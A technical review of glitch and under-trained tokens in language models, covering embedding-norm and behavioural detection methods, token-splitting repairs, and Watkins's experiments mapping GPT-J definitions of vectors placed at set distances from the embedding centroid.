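Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, tested the centroid rule on eight open models as a baseline for their own method. They divided each vocabulary into 50 clusters with k-means and labelled every token in the cluster nearest the centre as a glitch token. On average, 30% of the tokens in that cluster were glitch tokens by their behavioural test, about nine times the rate in a random sample, but the cluster contained only 24% of all glitch tokens. In ChatGLM-6B, it contained under 10%. These recall figures call for some caution, because Li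 and colleagues report 39% for a random half of the vocabulary, which should catch about 50%. Tokens near the centre are worth checking, but most glitch tokens in these models are outside that cluster.

### Tokens that a model cannot output

A position in the middle of the cloud could by itself explain why a model fails to repeat a token. A token's score is $h\cdot e_i$, where $h$ is the final hidden state and $e_i$ is the token's output row. Suppose that one row, $e_0$, lies inside the convex hull of the others, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Then it is a weighted average of other rows, $e_0=\sum_i a_i e_i$, with positive weights that add up to 1, and

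$$h\cdot e_0=\sum_i a_i\,(h\cdot e_i)\le \max_i\,(h\cdot e_i).$$

An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so some other token always scores at least as high. The two can tie only if all the tokens in the average have the same score, so greedy decoding would practically never pick the token, whatever the earlier layers compute.

Computing the hull of 50,257 points in 4,096 dimensions is not feasible, but random directions can roughly substitute for it. In one test on GPT-J's token embeddings, three million random directions replaced hidden states, and a program recorded the highest-scoring token for each. If every token had an equal chance, each would score highest about 60 times. In a control with random embeddings, every token scored highest between 16 and 146 times. With GPT-J's embeddings, the counts ranged from 0 to 1,760, and 510 tokens never scored highest. Those 510 tokens,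 about 1% of the vocabulary, included " SolidGoldMagikarp" and 85 (64%) of the 133 tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins had called "truly weird".

The other 48 weird tokens won at least once, so they can't be inside the hull. The model may still be able to output a token that never wins. Of the first 93 entries in the vocabulary, which are digits, letters and common punctuation, 72 never won either. GPT-J copied nonsense strings of letters and digits without a mistake, so it can presumably output many of them. Real hidden states are not random directions, and three million samples cover very little of a 4,096-dimensional space.

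The test mostly identifies tokens that lie near the centroid, so the result for " SolidGoldMagikarp" was almost inevitable. If the other tokens' offsets from the centroid have length 1 and spread evenly, the highest-scoring token for a random direction of length 1 typically scores about 0.066 more than the centroid. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from the centroid, so it would fall short even if the direction pointed straight at it.

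The test appears to have used GPT-J's input embeddings, but GPT-J is untied and computes token scores from a separate output matrix. It also adds a constant, or bias, to each token's score. The hull argument still works if we treat each token's bias as an extra coordinate of its row. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, could then determine whether each token lies inside the hull without building the hull. In GPT-2 XL, which is tied, the anomalous tokens lie on the outside of the cloud. A token there may well score highest for some hidden state, but the model won't output that token if it never produces such a state.

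### Land and Bartolo's method

Land and Bartolo's procedure works for both tied and untied models. They start with the tokenizer, setting aside unreachable tokens and tokens that contain only part of a character's bytes, because neither kind can be put into an ordinary prompt.

Next they compute an indicator. For an untied model, this is simply the norm of each input row, and the shortest rows are the most suspicious. For a tied model, they first need a reference set $R$ of rows that are known to be unused. These can be padding rows, reserved tokens, or single-byte tokens for bytes that never occur in valid text. They average the reference rows and measure each token's cosine distance from the result:

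$$u=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}e_i,\qquad C_i=1-\frac{e_i\cdot u}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}.$$

The smaller $C_i$ is, the more closely the token's direction matches that of the unused rows. Someone has to choose the reference set by hand, so the method isn't fully automatic for tied models.

The norms of GPT-J's token embeddings are only a weak signal of which tokens training barely touched. They are still enough, because the method only ranks tokens, and the tokens closest to GPT-J's centroid also tend to have the shortest vectors.

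Anisotropy makes all embeddings more similar, which could make the cosine indicator less reliable. To correct for this, Land and Bartolo tried subtracting the mean embedding from every row and, separately, removing the direction in which the rows vary most. Neither change helped consistently. In Gemma 2B, subtracting the mean raised the number of confirmed tokens from 3,161 to 3,310, while removing the main direction lowered it to 2,889. In Mistral 7B, subtracting the mean lowered the number of confirmed tokens from 63 to 54.

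The last step is to check the most suspicious 2% of tokens by prompting the model. One prompt shows about twenty identical examples of a device that copies its input. Another gives an example in which an assistant repeats a nonsense word and says it has no meaning, then asks what the token means. The third repeats the token many times. The program generates three tokens after each prompt and records the highest probability the model gives the tested token at any of those positions. If that maximum stays below 1% for all three prompts, the token counts as confirmed under-trained.

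| Model | Matrices | Tested | Confirmed | Share of tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | untied | 993 | 10 | 1% |
| GPT-2 XL | tied | 999 | 67 | 7% |
| Gemma 7B | tied | 5,117 | 800 | 16% |
| GPT-J | untied | 999 | 200 | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B | untied | 2,540 | 556 | 22% |
| Gemma 2B | tied | 5,117 | 3,161 | 62% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | untied | 2,966 | 2,450 | 83% |

Land and Bartolo always test 2% of tokens, and a model whose tokenizer suits its training data doesn't have that many under-trained ones, so a low share of confirmed tokens doesn't mean that the indicator failed. A high share is more worrying. In Qwen1.5 32B, 83% of the tested tokens are under-trained, so there are probably many more just below the cutoff.

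Land and Bartolo could check the ranking properly for OLMo v1.7 because its training data is public. The indicators followed how often each token appeared in training, from absent tokens to the most common ones. They also ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens and confirmed 191, compared with 175 when they tested only the top 2%. (Their main results give 178 for the same model.) The cutoff therefore missed about 16 tokens, which is 8% of those confirmed and only about one in 3,000 of the remaining 98% of the vocabulary.

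The prompts also misclassify some tokens. AI21's Jamba model has a token that marks the start of a text. The indicators show that this token occurred in training, but the model never gives it a probability above about one in a hundred million, presumably because it had only ever appeared as an input. The strict threshold and heavy repetition cause the opposite error. A token can pass because the model has just seen it twenty times, but still cause problems in an ordinary sentence.

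### Calibrating norm against frequency

The norm indicator relies on the assumption that more training makes an embedding longer. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured how well this assumption holds in four recent open models. Because the models' training data is secret, the researchers estimated how common each token was from 540 MB of public text in 33 languages and a guess at the proportions of English, Chinese, code and so on in the training data.

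They also ran a check with a known answer, using tokens that can't appear in correctly encoded training text. Byte-level tokenizers have a token for each of the 256 possible bytes, but 13 of these bytes can't occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. Two of them, 0xC0 and 0xC1, would start a two-byte code for a character that fits in one byte, and the other eleven, 0xF5 to 0xFF, would start codes beyond the end of the Unicode range. For comparison, Zhang, Tong and colleagues used padding rows or reserved tokens that the models had never seen.

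In Qwen3.8-27B, the padding rows have a median norm of 0.228, while ordinary tokens have a median of 0.93. Twelve of the thirteen impossible bytes have norms within the range of 99% of the padding rows. The other, 0xFE, exceeds the upper limit by 0.0002, but at least one of thirteen untouched rows would exceed that limit by chance about one time in eight. In all four models, these thirteen were the only bytes from 0x80 upwards whose embeddings were far shorter than those of trained tokens. Three legal bytes, 0xF1 to 0xF3, never appeared in the 540 MB sample, but their norms in Qwen3.8-27B are between 0.70 and 0.95, so they must have appeared in its training data.

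The spread in the padding rows' lengths also fits untouched random numbers. Random vectors with 5,120 components, the size of Qwen3.8-27B's embeddings, vary in length by about 1%, so the 99th percentile should be 0.233, as measured. But weight decay would shrink every row by the same factor and preserve the relative spread, so the spread can't be used to tell whether 0.228 was their original length.

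Among ordinary tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, the median norm rises with frequency, from 0.78 for tokens that occur about once in 180 million to 1.11 for those that occur about once in 5,600. It then falls to 1.05 for the most common tokens. Qwen3.5-9B has the same vocabulary, but its median norm peaks at a lower frequency, reaching 0.96 before falling to 0.79. In MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, the norm rises over the whole frequency range. Zhang, Tong and colleagues attribute the fall to the representation degeneration that Gao and colleagues described, and argue that it pulls the most frequent tokens towards the common direction. But Gao and colleagues attributed that drift to rare words, so this explanation needs to be tested separately.

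Because norms fall again among the most common tokens, a norm of 1.05 in Qwen3.8-27B could belong to a moderately common token or to one of the most common. Zhang, Tong and colleagues estimated the frequency of the legal high bytes from their norms. Their estimate was within a factor of four for Qwen3.8-27B and within about 12% for MiniMax, but about 50 to 60 times too low for Qwen3.5-9B and MiniCPM5-2B. The fall has little effect on detecting untrained tokens, which are at the rare end of the curve. In Qwen3.8-27B, a threshold can go in the wide gap between norms of 0.23 and 0.78. That model's output matrix would be no use for this, because its row norms barely correlate with frequency (0.03, against 0.68 for the input matrix).

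### Clusters, activations and entropy

Other detection methods start from misbehaviour instead of training history. Li and colleagues noticed that glitch tokens tend to lie close to one another in embedding space, and built a tool called GlitchHunter around this. It connects each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, weights the connections by distance, and divides the resulting graph into clusters. It then tests a 5% sample from each cluster by prompting the model, discards the clusters in which it finds no glitch tokens, and repeats the process with the rest until nothing more drops out. (The published pseudocode keeps a cluster when its share of glitch tokens is greater than or equal to a threshold, and Li and colleagues set the threshold to zero. Taken literally, that would keep every cluster.)

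On eight models, 99.4% of the tokens GlitchHunter reported were glitch tokens, but it found only 63% of the glitch tokens that an exhaustive search finds. It took between 41 minutes and about two hours per model, compared with about six hours on average for testing the whole vocabulary. Sampling explains at least some of the misses, because a 5% sample can easily miss a few glitch tokens in a large cluster of ordinary ones.

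In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) recorded attention weights and the intermediate values of the feed-forward networks in Llama-2-7b-chat after it read each token. The feed-forward values clustered tightly for ordinary tokens and scattered widely for glitch tokens, with the largest gap in the later layers, from about the 19th to the 31st. Their tool compresses these recordings to a few dimensions, trains a classifier on a small labelled sample of tokens, and applies it to the rest of the vocabulary. Its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) averaged 0.86 over five models, and it took about 40% less time than earlier methods. The classifier needs labelled examples from each model, so its accuracy is limited by the accuracy of the test that produced the labels.

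A third tool, GlitchMiner, searches for tokens that maximize the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's next prediction. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to try next. High entropy fits Rumbelow and Watkins's guess that many completions to a glitch token are almost equally probable, but GlitchMiner would miss a token that the model confidently mistakes for another.

Land and Bartolo's indicators are the place to start when looking for tokens that lacked training, because they need only the weights and take seconds to compute. The behavioural tools detect glitches instead, and their precision and recall depend on the definition of a glitch.

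### How many there are depends on the test

The choice of test can change the count by a factor of about 40. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. By this definition, 17.17% of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary are glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo confirmed 0.43% of the vocabulary as under-trained in Llama 3 8B, whose vocabulary is the same size.

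| Model | Source | A token counts if the model | Tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Land and Bartolo | gives it under 1% probability in all three prompts | 556 | 0.43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Tang and colleagues | fails to repeat it | 11,733 | 9.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Tang and colleagues | fails to repeat or spell it | 16,579 | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Tang and colleagues | fails to repeat, spell or measure it | 22,026 | 17.2% |
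| Llama 2 7B | Land and Bartolo | gives it under 1% probability in all three prompts | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Zhang, Bai and colleagues | fails to repeat it | 6,425 | 20.1% |

The spelling and length tests account for only about half of Tang and colleagues' total. The larger difference is in how the two studies test repetition, because Land and Bartolo's test is much easier to pass. A token given a 30% probability passes their test, but fails Tang and colleagues' test if another answer is more likely. Tang and colleagues ask once and require the answer to match the token byte for byte. Land and Bartolo noticed that models often drop a leading space after a quotation mark, even with normal tokens, and an exact match may count that as a failure. Their cutoff doesn't explain the difference, because even if all 2,540 tokens they tested had failed, they would have counted 2% of the vocabulary,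 not 9%.

The prompt's wording also affects how many glitch tokens a test finds. Li and colleagues' recall figures imply about 2,300 in Llama-2-7b-chat, little more than a third of the 6,425 that Zhang, Bai and colleagues found in the same model. Li and colleagues gave worked examples and supplied the opening words of the answer, whereas Zhang, Bai and colleagues asked a question with neither.

A model's failure to spell a token is also weak evidence that the token lacked training. The model receives each token as a single vector, without its letters, so it has to learn the spelling from other text. Tang and colleagues point out that the models pass the length test on at least 80% of their vocabularies, so they have some ability to count characters. But a word can be common in text that never spells it out. A quarter of the glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B fail only the length test, and it would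 be wrong to call these under-trained without looking at their embeddings.

### Models with secret weights

Outsiders can study commercial models only by testing their behaviour. Land and Bartolo asked such models to reformat a list of passwords in Python without changing a character. The list contained tokens that were under-trained in open models with the same or a related tokenizer. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o failed on many of these tokens, such as "useRalative". GPT-4o has a new tokenizer and different problem tokens, including phrases that seem to come from Chinese advertisements. Claude 2.1 also failed on some tokens, but the Claude 3 models, which use a different tokenizer, failed on none of those.

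Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they did not test these models. For GPT-6 they cite a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum about ChatGPT repeating tokens endlessly. For Claude Opus 5 they cite "Opus 5 glitch text", a post on the forum LessWrong by a user called Hruss. For GPT-5 they cite another LessWrong post, Lennart Finke's "What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data", whose title names OpenAI's open-weight model, not GPT-5. These reports justify testing the models but don't show how common the problem is, and an endless loop can have causes other than a badly trained token.

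### Repairs as a test of the embedding

If a token's own embedding is at fault, the model should be able to handle the same text when it is split into other tokens. Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome", a single token that is the name behind a well-known icon library. When asked about it, a model described a game about building forts. When the name was written with a space, as "fort awesome", the model described the icon library.

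Their tool, GlitchPatch, splits glitch tokens into normal tokens without changing the text. For each glitch token, it lists the sequences of normal tokens that produce the same bytes and uses a quick score to select up to eight. It tries these in full prompts and accepts the best one only if it passes further checks. When the glitch token later appears in an input, the tool substitutes the accepted sequence. The model's weights stay the same. Across ten models, this repaired 85.10% of glitch tokens on average. The tool can't repair glitch tokens that can't be built from other tokens. In Qwen3.8-27B, these are 5% of glitch tokens, mostly single bytes and very short strings.

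The 85% overstates how often the embedding alone causes the failure, because GlitchPatch can choose among several splits. When Tang and colleagues instead gave each token one fixed split, such as the two pieces from its last merge or its individual characters, they repaired only 32% to 54% on the three models they tried. So for many tokens, bypassing the embedding was not enough without the right split. Searching over eight candidates will also repair some tokens whose original failure was borderline, even though the final test uses new wording.

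Splitting tokens can also create new failures. Tang and colleagues deleted the merge rules behind every glitch token in Llama-3.1-8B. This repaired 37% of them, but 10% of the normal tokens began to fail, and the overall share of glitch tokens rose from 17.2% to 18.9%. In Qwen3.8-27B, the glitch token "rastructure" is an intermediate step in building "Infrastructure", so deleting its rule split the longer word into three pieces, and the model then failed on the word. Evidently, a model can struggle with a familiar word just because it is split into unfamiliar pieces.

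The average repair rate is still 82% when only tokens that fail the repetition test are counted. Smaller pieces might make spelling and counting easier for reasons unrelated to training, but that can't explain most of the repairs. Tang and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted the 32 tokens that followed a glitch token in a passage. Repairing the glitch token reduced the loss on this same following text by 3.8% on average. The effect is modest, but measuring it doesn't require asking the model about the token itself.

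The most direct evidence comes from GlitchEdit, an earlier method that Tang and colleagues ran for comparison. It changes only the faulty embedding, by mixing it with those of normal tokens nearby. This repaired 58% of glitch tokens on average, although in models with tied embeddings it also changes the output row, which may account for part of the gain. The result locates the fault in the embedding for more than half of the tokens, but it doesn't prove a lack of training, because a common token can also have a vector that carries too little information about its spelling.

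## Generating definitions at set distances from the centroid

Overwriting an embedding, as GlitchEdit does, also lets an experimenter insert a vector that belongs to no token. In his definition experiments with GPT-J, Watkins placed such vectors at random around the centroid, along the ray from the centroid through a known word, on the straight line between two words, and at random around a chosen point. He used the same definition prompt throughout and mainly varied how he picked the vector.

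### The procedure

To sample random points at a set distance:

1. Compute the centroid $c$ of the token embeddings, leaving out the padding rows. (GPT-J has 143 of them.)
2. Draw a number from a standard normal distribution for each of the $d$ dimensions. Together these numbers form a vector $g$. Divide it by its length to get a direction, $u = g/\lVert g\rVert$.
3. Choose a radius $R$ and form the point $x = c + Ru$.
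4. Replace one row of the embedding matrix with $x$, and put that row's token between the first pair of quotation marks in the definition prompt, "A typical definition of '[vector]' would be '".
5. Generate text by greedy decoding, up to the closing quotation mark or a fixed number of tokens, and save it together with $x$.
6. Repeat with fresh directions, then move on to the next radius.

A Gaussian vector is equally likely to point in any direction. If each component were drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 instead, the vectors would fill a cube, which extends further towards its corners, so diagonal directions would come up too often. Dividing the vector by its length gives $u$ a length of 1, so $x$ lies exactly $R$ from the centroid.

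Replacing a row is harmless in GPT-J, because its output matrix is separate. A tied model such as GPT-2 would also use the new row to score the next token. A vector 10,000 long could score thousands of times higher than any real token, and the model would output the stand-in token over and over. Feeding the vectors directly to the first layer, which common software libraries allow, avoids this. Very large radii also require 32-bit arithmetic, because layer normalisation adds up the squares of the components. At a radius of 22,000 the sum is about 480 million, and the usual half-precision format can't hold a number above 65,504.

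The prompt calls for a definition because a definition must state some meaning, and the quotation mark at the end leads the model to write a self-contained phrase. But the wording implies that the vector stands for a word. GPT-J gives a definition for practically any vector, so a fluent answer is no evidence that the vector means anything.

Under greedy decoding, any difference between two runs with the same prompt comes from their vectors, apart from rounding errors. But the text shows only the most probable token at each step. If two continuations have probabilities of 51% and 49%, a tiny shift can reverse their order and change the rest of the sentence. A gradual change in the model's predictions can therefore cause an abrupt change in the text. Saving the probabilities of the first few tokens would reveal this with almost no overhead.

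Watkins also measured the radius from the origin, but found no orderly sequence of themes. The origin itself gave "a person who is a member of a group", but random points only 0.05 away gave definitions as varied as those from points about 1.7 from the centroid. This is partly because all the points near the origin are at almost the same distance from the centroid. A random point 0.05 from the origin is about 1.72 from the centroid, and one at a distance of 1 is only 1.99 from it. A point 5 from the origin is 5.3 from the centroid, so the choice of centre should hardly matter farther out.

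### Random points

*Mapping the semantic void* describes a survey of 100 random points at each of 112 radii. The radii run from $e^{-4}$ (0.018) to $e^{10}$ (22,026), and the exponent rises in steps of an eighth, so each radius is 13% larger than the one before. The post's counts are slightly inconsistent. Steps of an eighth give 113 radii if both ends count, and the post mentions 6,000 outputs in one place, although 100 points at each of 112 radii make 11,200.

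Such a scale covers six orders of magnitude with 112 radii, but only one of them, at exactly 1, is in the token zone. The neighbouring radii are 0.88 and 1.13. Around 80 of the radii lie beyond the token zone.

Close to the centroid, GPT-J usually gave the same definition as at the centroid, "a person who is not a member of a group". By a distance of 0.5, positive versions had appeared, such as "a person who is a member of a group or organization". At a distance of about 1, group membership was still the main theme, and the only other common themes were power over others, states of being and the ability to do something.

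Definitions became more varied outside the token zone and began to mention religious orders, royalty, discrimination, landscapes and holes. Animals first appeared at a distance of around 1.2 and plants at around 2.4. Between about 2 and 200, many definitions described small objects, often round, flat, sharp or yellowish-white, made of metal, cloth, stone or wood. Some definitions combined several of these themes, such as "to make a hole in something with a sharp instrument". Watkins found the most variety at distances of 5 to 10, which surprised him because the real tokens are at about 1. He also noticed that the definitions rarely referred to anything modern. Beyond about 500, the definitions became generic again, and most described a member of a group with some common characteristic.

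The distances at which themes first appear are approximate. A theme that makes up 3% of the definitions at some radius has a 5% chance of being absent from a sample of 100. For common themes, the margin of error at a single radius is up to 10 percentage points either way, so one high bar in a chart is weak evidence of a real increase unless the neighbouring bars are high too.

In a comment under the post, Watkins reported that GPT-J completed the prompt with "A person who is a member of a group" when there was nothing between the quotation marks. The most frequent definition near the centroid and far from it is therefore almost the same as the one GPT-J gives for an empty string. A definition of a small round seed or a steep-sided valley is better evidence that the vector affected the output than a definition about group membership.

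### Along the ray through a word

Random directions never pass near a particular word. To see how a known meaning changes with distance, *Mapping the semantic void II* uses the direction of a token $e$ instead of a random one:

$$x = c + R\,\frac{e-c}{\lVert e-c\rVert} .$$

Watkins used the ten words from his midpoint measurements, which he had picked because GPT-J could define them well. He divided the distance from the centroid to each token into ten steps, the distance from the token out to 250 into about 50, and the rest up to 1,000 into five. He often added more points where the definition changed.

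The token " broccoli" lies 0.985 from the centroid, and GPT-J defined it as "a vegetable with a green head and a stalk". Closer to the centroid, the definition still described a vegetable, usually a member of the cabbage family, down to a distance of 0.5258. At 0.5256 it was "a person who is a member of the British Royal Family". Slightly closer in, the definitions were general phrases about groups, and from 0.197 inwards the definition was the same as at the centroid. Farther from the centroid than the token, GPT-J still described a vegetable at 145.3957, almost 150 times the token's own distance, but at 145.4402 it described a person in a group with common attitudes, beliefs and practices.

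The other nine words followed the same pattern. The table shows the smallest and largest distances from the centroid at which GPT-J still gave a definition that fits the word.

| Word | Token's distance | Closest fitting definition | Farthest fitting definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.973 | 0.487 | 201 |
| transistor | 0.996 | 0.558 | 126 |
| broccoli | 0.985 | 0.526 | 145 |
| Laos | 1.025 | 0.615 | 118 |
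| purple | 0.999 | 0.559 | 180 |
| radio | 1.028 | 0.575 | 177 |
| laundry | 1.071 | 0.643 | 129 |
| DNA | 1.001 | 0.500 | 146 |
| thief | 0.975 | 0.556 | 201 |
| trumpet | 1.004 | 0.472 | 227 |

Whether a definition fits is partly a matter of judgement. For " Laos", the table includes only definitions of a country, but GPT-J still mentioned the Communist Party of the Lao People's Democratic Republic as far out as 200. The fitting range for " DNA" has a gap at 130 to 136, where GPT-J defined it as a thread for joining two pieces of material. After the definitions stopped describing a molecule, GPT-J still described a thread at 155 to 185, "usually of silk, used in weaving, embroidery".

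All ten inner limits fall between 0.47 and 0.60 times the token's own distance from the centroid, so a word needs roughly half of its offset to keep its definition. The outer limits range from 118 to 227.

Most of the rays were sampled too sparsely just outside the token zone. The outer steps were about 5 long, so the first point beyond " broccoli" is at 5.9 and the first beyond " London" is at 7.0. At 7.0, GPT-J gave the definition "a person from London", but farther out it defined the city again. Logarithmic steps would be better here as well in a repeat of the experiment, because a definition could change and change back between 1 and 6 without appearing in the samples.

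The rays show that direction from the centroid also matters over a wide range of distances, though Watkins had called distance the key to the decay of meaning. At a distance of 50, GPT-J defined random points as its usual mixture of insects, stones and clergymen, but it defined the point on the broccoli ray as a vegetable with a large head and a stalk. The choice of word makes little difference only near the two ends of the ray. As a reader of *Mapping the semantic void II* remarked, GPT-J gives much the same definition whichever token's offset is enlarged, and a very similar one when the offset is shrunk.

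### Between two words

On the straight line between tokens $a$ and $b$, a fraction $t$ of the way along, the point is

$$x = (1-t)\,a + t\,b, \qquad x - c = (1-t)(a-c) + t\,(b-c) .$$

A point that is a fraction $t$ of the way from one word's embedding to another's has an offset from the centroid equal to $1-t$ times the first word's offset plus $t$ times the second's. During his midpoint measurements, Watkins moved between the words in ten steps of about 0.14 each and recorded GPT-J's definition at every step, for all 45 pairs of words.

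For " radio" and " laundry", GPT-J gave the same definition from the start to step 3, describing radio as a broadcast medium that uses electromagnetic waves. It still described broadcasting at step 5. Step 6 gave "a place where people go to buy or sell things", and step 7 gave "a place where clothes are washed". From step 8 on, the definition was a verb, to wash.

The switch is consistently near the middle. In the 42 pairs that start from one of Watkins's first seven words, GPT-J's first definition relating to the second word always comes between step 4 and step 7. The switch happens later for some starting words than for others. When the starting word is " London", no definition relating to the second word appears before step 6. When it is " broccoli", definitions of " radio", " DNA" and " thief" all appear by step 4.

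This position is expected from the results along the rays, where a word on its own keeps its meaning down to about half of its offset. Halfway along the line between two words, both are at half their offset. Definitions around the middle might therefore be generic, and in about a third of the 42 pairs GPT-J did give one or two there that suit neither word. Between " purple" and " radio" it gave "a person who is not a member of a particular group", and between " London" and " radio" it described a place where people drink and socialise. In the other pairs, the definition changed more or less directly from the first word's to the second's.

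Watkins had hoped for stranger results, such as a gradual blend of broccoli and transistor, but when he looked closely at the boundary for several pairs, he reported a hard border. A few pairs did blend. At the midpoint of " Laos" and " trumpet", GPT-J described a musical instrument of the trumpet family used in traditional music, and just past the midpoint of " purple" and " trumpet", it described a large fragrant flower with a trumpet-shaped red or purple corolla. But greedy decoding produces a hard border wherever one opening word overtakes another as the most probable, so these texts can't show whether the underlying change is sudden. The probabilities of "vegetable" and "device" might change gradually along the line.

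### Noise around a point

The fourth experiment starts from a fixed vector and adds noise $n$ of a set length $r$ in a random direction, drawn in the same way as $u$. Watkins added this noise both to vectors without tokens and to his ten words.

For the vectors without tokens, Watkins sampled at distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 from the centroid until he had 54 points with varied definitions. This took a while at 0.5 and 1, because almost all the definitions there were about group membership. He then added 100 noise vectors of each of nine lengths, from 0.1 to 2.1, to each point and compared the new definitions with the original. With noise of length 0.1, most points usually kept the same definition. The original wording became rarer as the noise vectors got longer, often following a curve that looked to Watkins like a power law. Since he chose the 54 points for their variety, they show how noise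 affects unusual definitions, and a random set of points might behave differently.

Random noise moves a vector a little in every direction, so it can show how much disturbance a definition survives, but not which feature of the vector carried the meaning. The experiments in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) instead moved word embeddings along directions with a known meaning, such as soft–hard, and had language models rate the words as people do in a psychological questionnaire. The ratings on other scales also changed, in proportion to the cosine between each scale's direction and the chosen one. In GPT-J's space, random noise is almost perpendicular to any such direction, so noise of length 1 would typically shift a word by only about 0.016 along soft–hard.

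For the ten words, Watkins used seven noise lengths from 0.1 to 4.6, with 100 vectors of each. The noise does two things at once. It changes the direction from the centroid, and it also pushes the point outwards. Noise is nearly perpendicular to a token's offset $z$, so for a token at distance 1 the new distance is about $\sqrt{1+r^2}$, which already takes the point to 1.31 when $r = 0.85$. To separate the two effects, Watkins ran a second version in which he brought each point back to the token's own distance:

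$$x' = c + \lVert z\rVert\,\frac{z+n}{\lVert z+n\rVert} .$$

This step also changes how far the point is from the token, and a right-angled triangle shows by how much. Take an offset of length 1 and noise of length $r$ at right angles to it. Seen from the centroid, the noisy point lies at an angle $\theta = \arctan r$ from the token. Rescaling does not alter the angle, but puts both points on a sphere of radius 1, where the straight-line distance between them is

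$$D = 2\sin\!\left(\tfrac12\arctan r\right) .$$

However long the noise is, $D$ stays below $\sqrt2$. Watkins, who measured these distances by sampling, was puzzled by how little they varied. The same triangle explains this too. If the cosine between noise and offset is $a$ instead of zero, $\cos\theta$ changes by approximately $a\sin^3\theta$, and since $D^2 = 2-2\cos\theta$, $D$ changes by that amount divided by $D$. The cosine has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, which gives

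$$\sigma_D \approx \frac{\sin^3\theta}{D\sqrt d} .$$

| Noise length $r$ | Distance from centroid before rescaling | $D$, calculated | $D$, measured | $\sigma_D$, calculated | $\sigma_D$, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.85 | 1.31 | 0.690 | 0.683 | 0.0062 | 0.0062 |
| 1.6 | 1.89 | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.0098 | 0.0098 |
| 2.35 | 2.55 | 1.103 | 1.102 | 0.0110 | 0.0111 |
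| 3.1 | 3.26 | 1.177 | 1.215 | 0.0114 | 0.0118 |
| 3.85 | 3.98 | 1.224 | 1.250 | 0.0116 | 0.0117 |
| 4.6 | 4.71 | 1.255 | 1.271 | 0.0116 | 0.0118 |

The predicted spreads match the measured ones almost perfectly, and the only fact about GPT-J used to predict them is its number of dimensions. The mean distances agree less well. At $r = 3.1$ the measured value is 0.038 higher than predicted. That is several times the standard deviation of a single point, so chance can't explain it, but the token's own distance from the centroid might. For a token at distance $s$, the formula becomes $2s\sin(\tfrac12\arctan(r/s))$, which gives the measured 0.683 if $s = 0.97$ and the measured 1.215 if $s = 1.04$. Both are ordinary distances for a token, but no single distance fits both rows. Perhaps the rows come from different tokens, although Watkins presents them as figures for one typical token.

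Without rescaling, traces of the original definitions remained even with the longest noise, which was 4.6 times the length of the token's offset. With rescaling, they had almost disappeared once the point was more than 1 from the token. At $D = 1$, the formula gives an angle of 60 degrees, whose cosine is 0.5, so the point keeps half of the word's offset. This is about the same limit as on the rays and near the midpoints.

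Rescaling a noisy point changes its distance from the centroid without changing its direction. With noise of length 4.6, GPT-J sometimes still recognised the word at a distance of 4.7 but almost never at a distance of 1. Neither direction nor distance alone determines the definition. Direction seems to matter more when the point is farther out, probably because the centroid then makes up a smaller part of the whole vector.

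### Random points in the token zone

The survey of 112 radii had only 100 points in the token zone, so Watkins later sampled another 1,000 there. He sorted their definitions by theme:

| Theme | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | 62.9% | "a person who is a member of a group or organization" |
| Agency | 13.4% | "to be able to do something" |
| Making something | 10.5% | "to make a distinction between two things" |
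| States of being | 6.9% | "to be in a state of readiness to act" |

These four themes cover 93.7% of the definitions. Only eight of the 1,000 definitions, including "the art of healing" and "to be a doctor", fell outside the categories Watkins knew from his first survey. The margin of error for the membership share is about 3 percentage points.

All these points were at a typical distance from the centroid. A random point at distance 1 also has a typical norm and a typical cosine to the centroid, so it cannot be distinguished from an ordinary token by these three measures. But GPT-J defines an ordinary word at that distance specifically and correctly, while it nearly always gives a stock phrase for a random point, so a vector can be typical by all three measures without being meaningful.

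Sampling more random points would not help find specific definitions in the token zone. If a point there must keep about half of a token's offset from the centroid before GPT-J defines it as that word, its direction from the centroid must have a cosine of at least 0.5 with the token's. For a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, that is 32 standard deviations from zero, and the chance of reaching it for any of the 50,257 tokens is less than one in $10^{250}$. The regions around the words exist but occupy almost none of the space, so an experimenter looking for specific definitions has to start from tokens, for instance by moving along the lines between them.

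Sampling evenly by volume between radii of 0.9 and 1.1 puts nearly all the points very close to 1.1, because in 4,096 dimensions about 98% of the shell's volume lies within 0.001 of its outer edge. To cover the whole range, one can pick the radius first, either evenly or from the distances of real tokens, and then draw a direction.

### Rewording the prompt

All the results so far come from one sentence with minor variations, such as "is" in Watkins's first survey where later versions have "would be". In an appendix to *Mapping the semantic void*, he reports trying two other openings, "According to the dictionary" and "According to the Oxford English Dictionary", each followed by the vector in quotation marks and the word "means". For each, he sampled 50 points at 18 distances from 0.1 to 10,000.

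The biggest change was near the centroid. At a distance of 0.1, the dictionary prompt gave "'to be' or 'to become'" about 90% of the time and never mentioned a group, while the Oxford prompt gave "'to be' or 'to have'" 95% of the time. Group membership began to appear only at about 0.9 with the dictionary prompt and became noticeable between 1 and 2 with the Oxford prompt. GPT-J's description of the centroid as a person who is not a member of a group is therefore specific to one prompt, and a prompt that ends in "means" seems to steer the model towards verbs.

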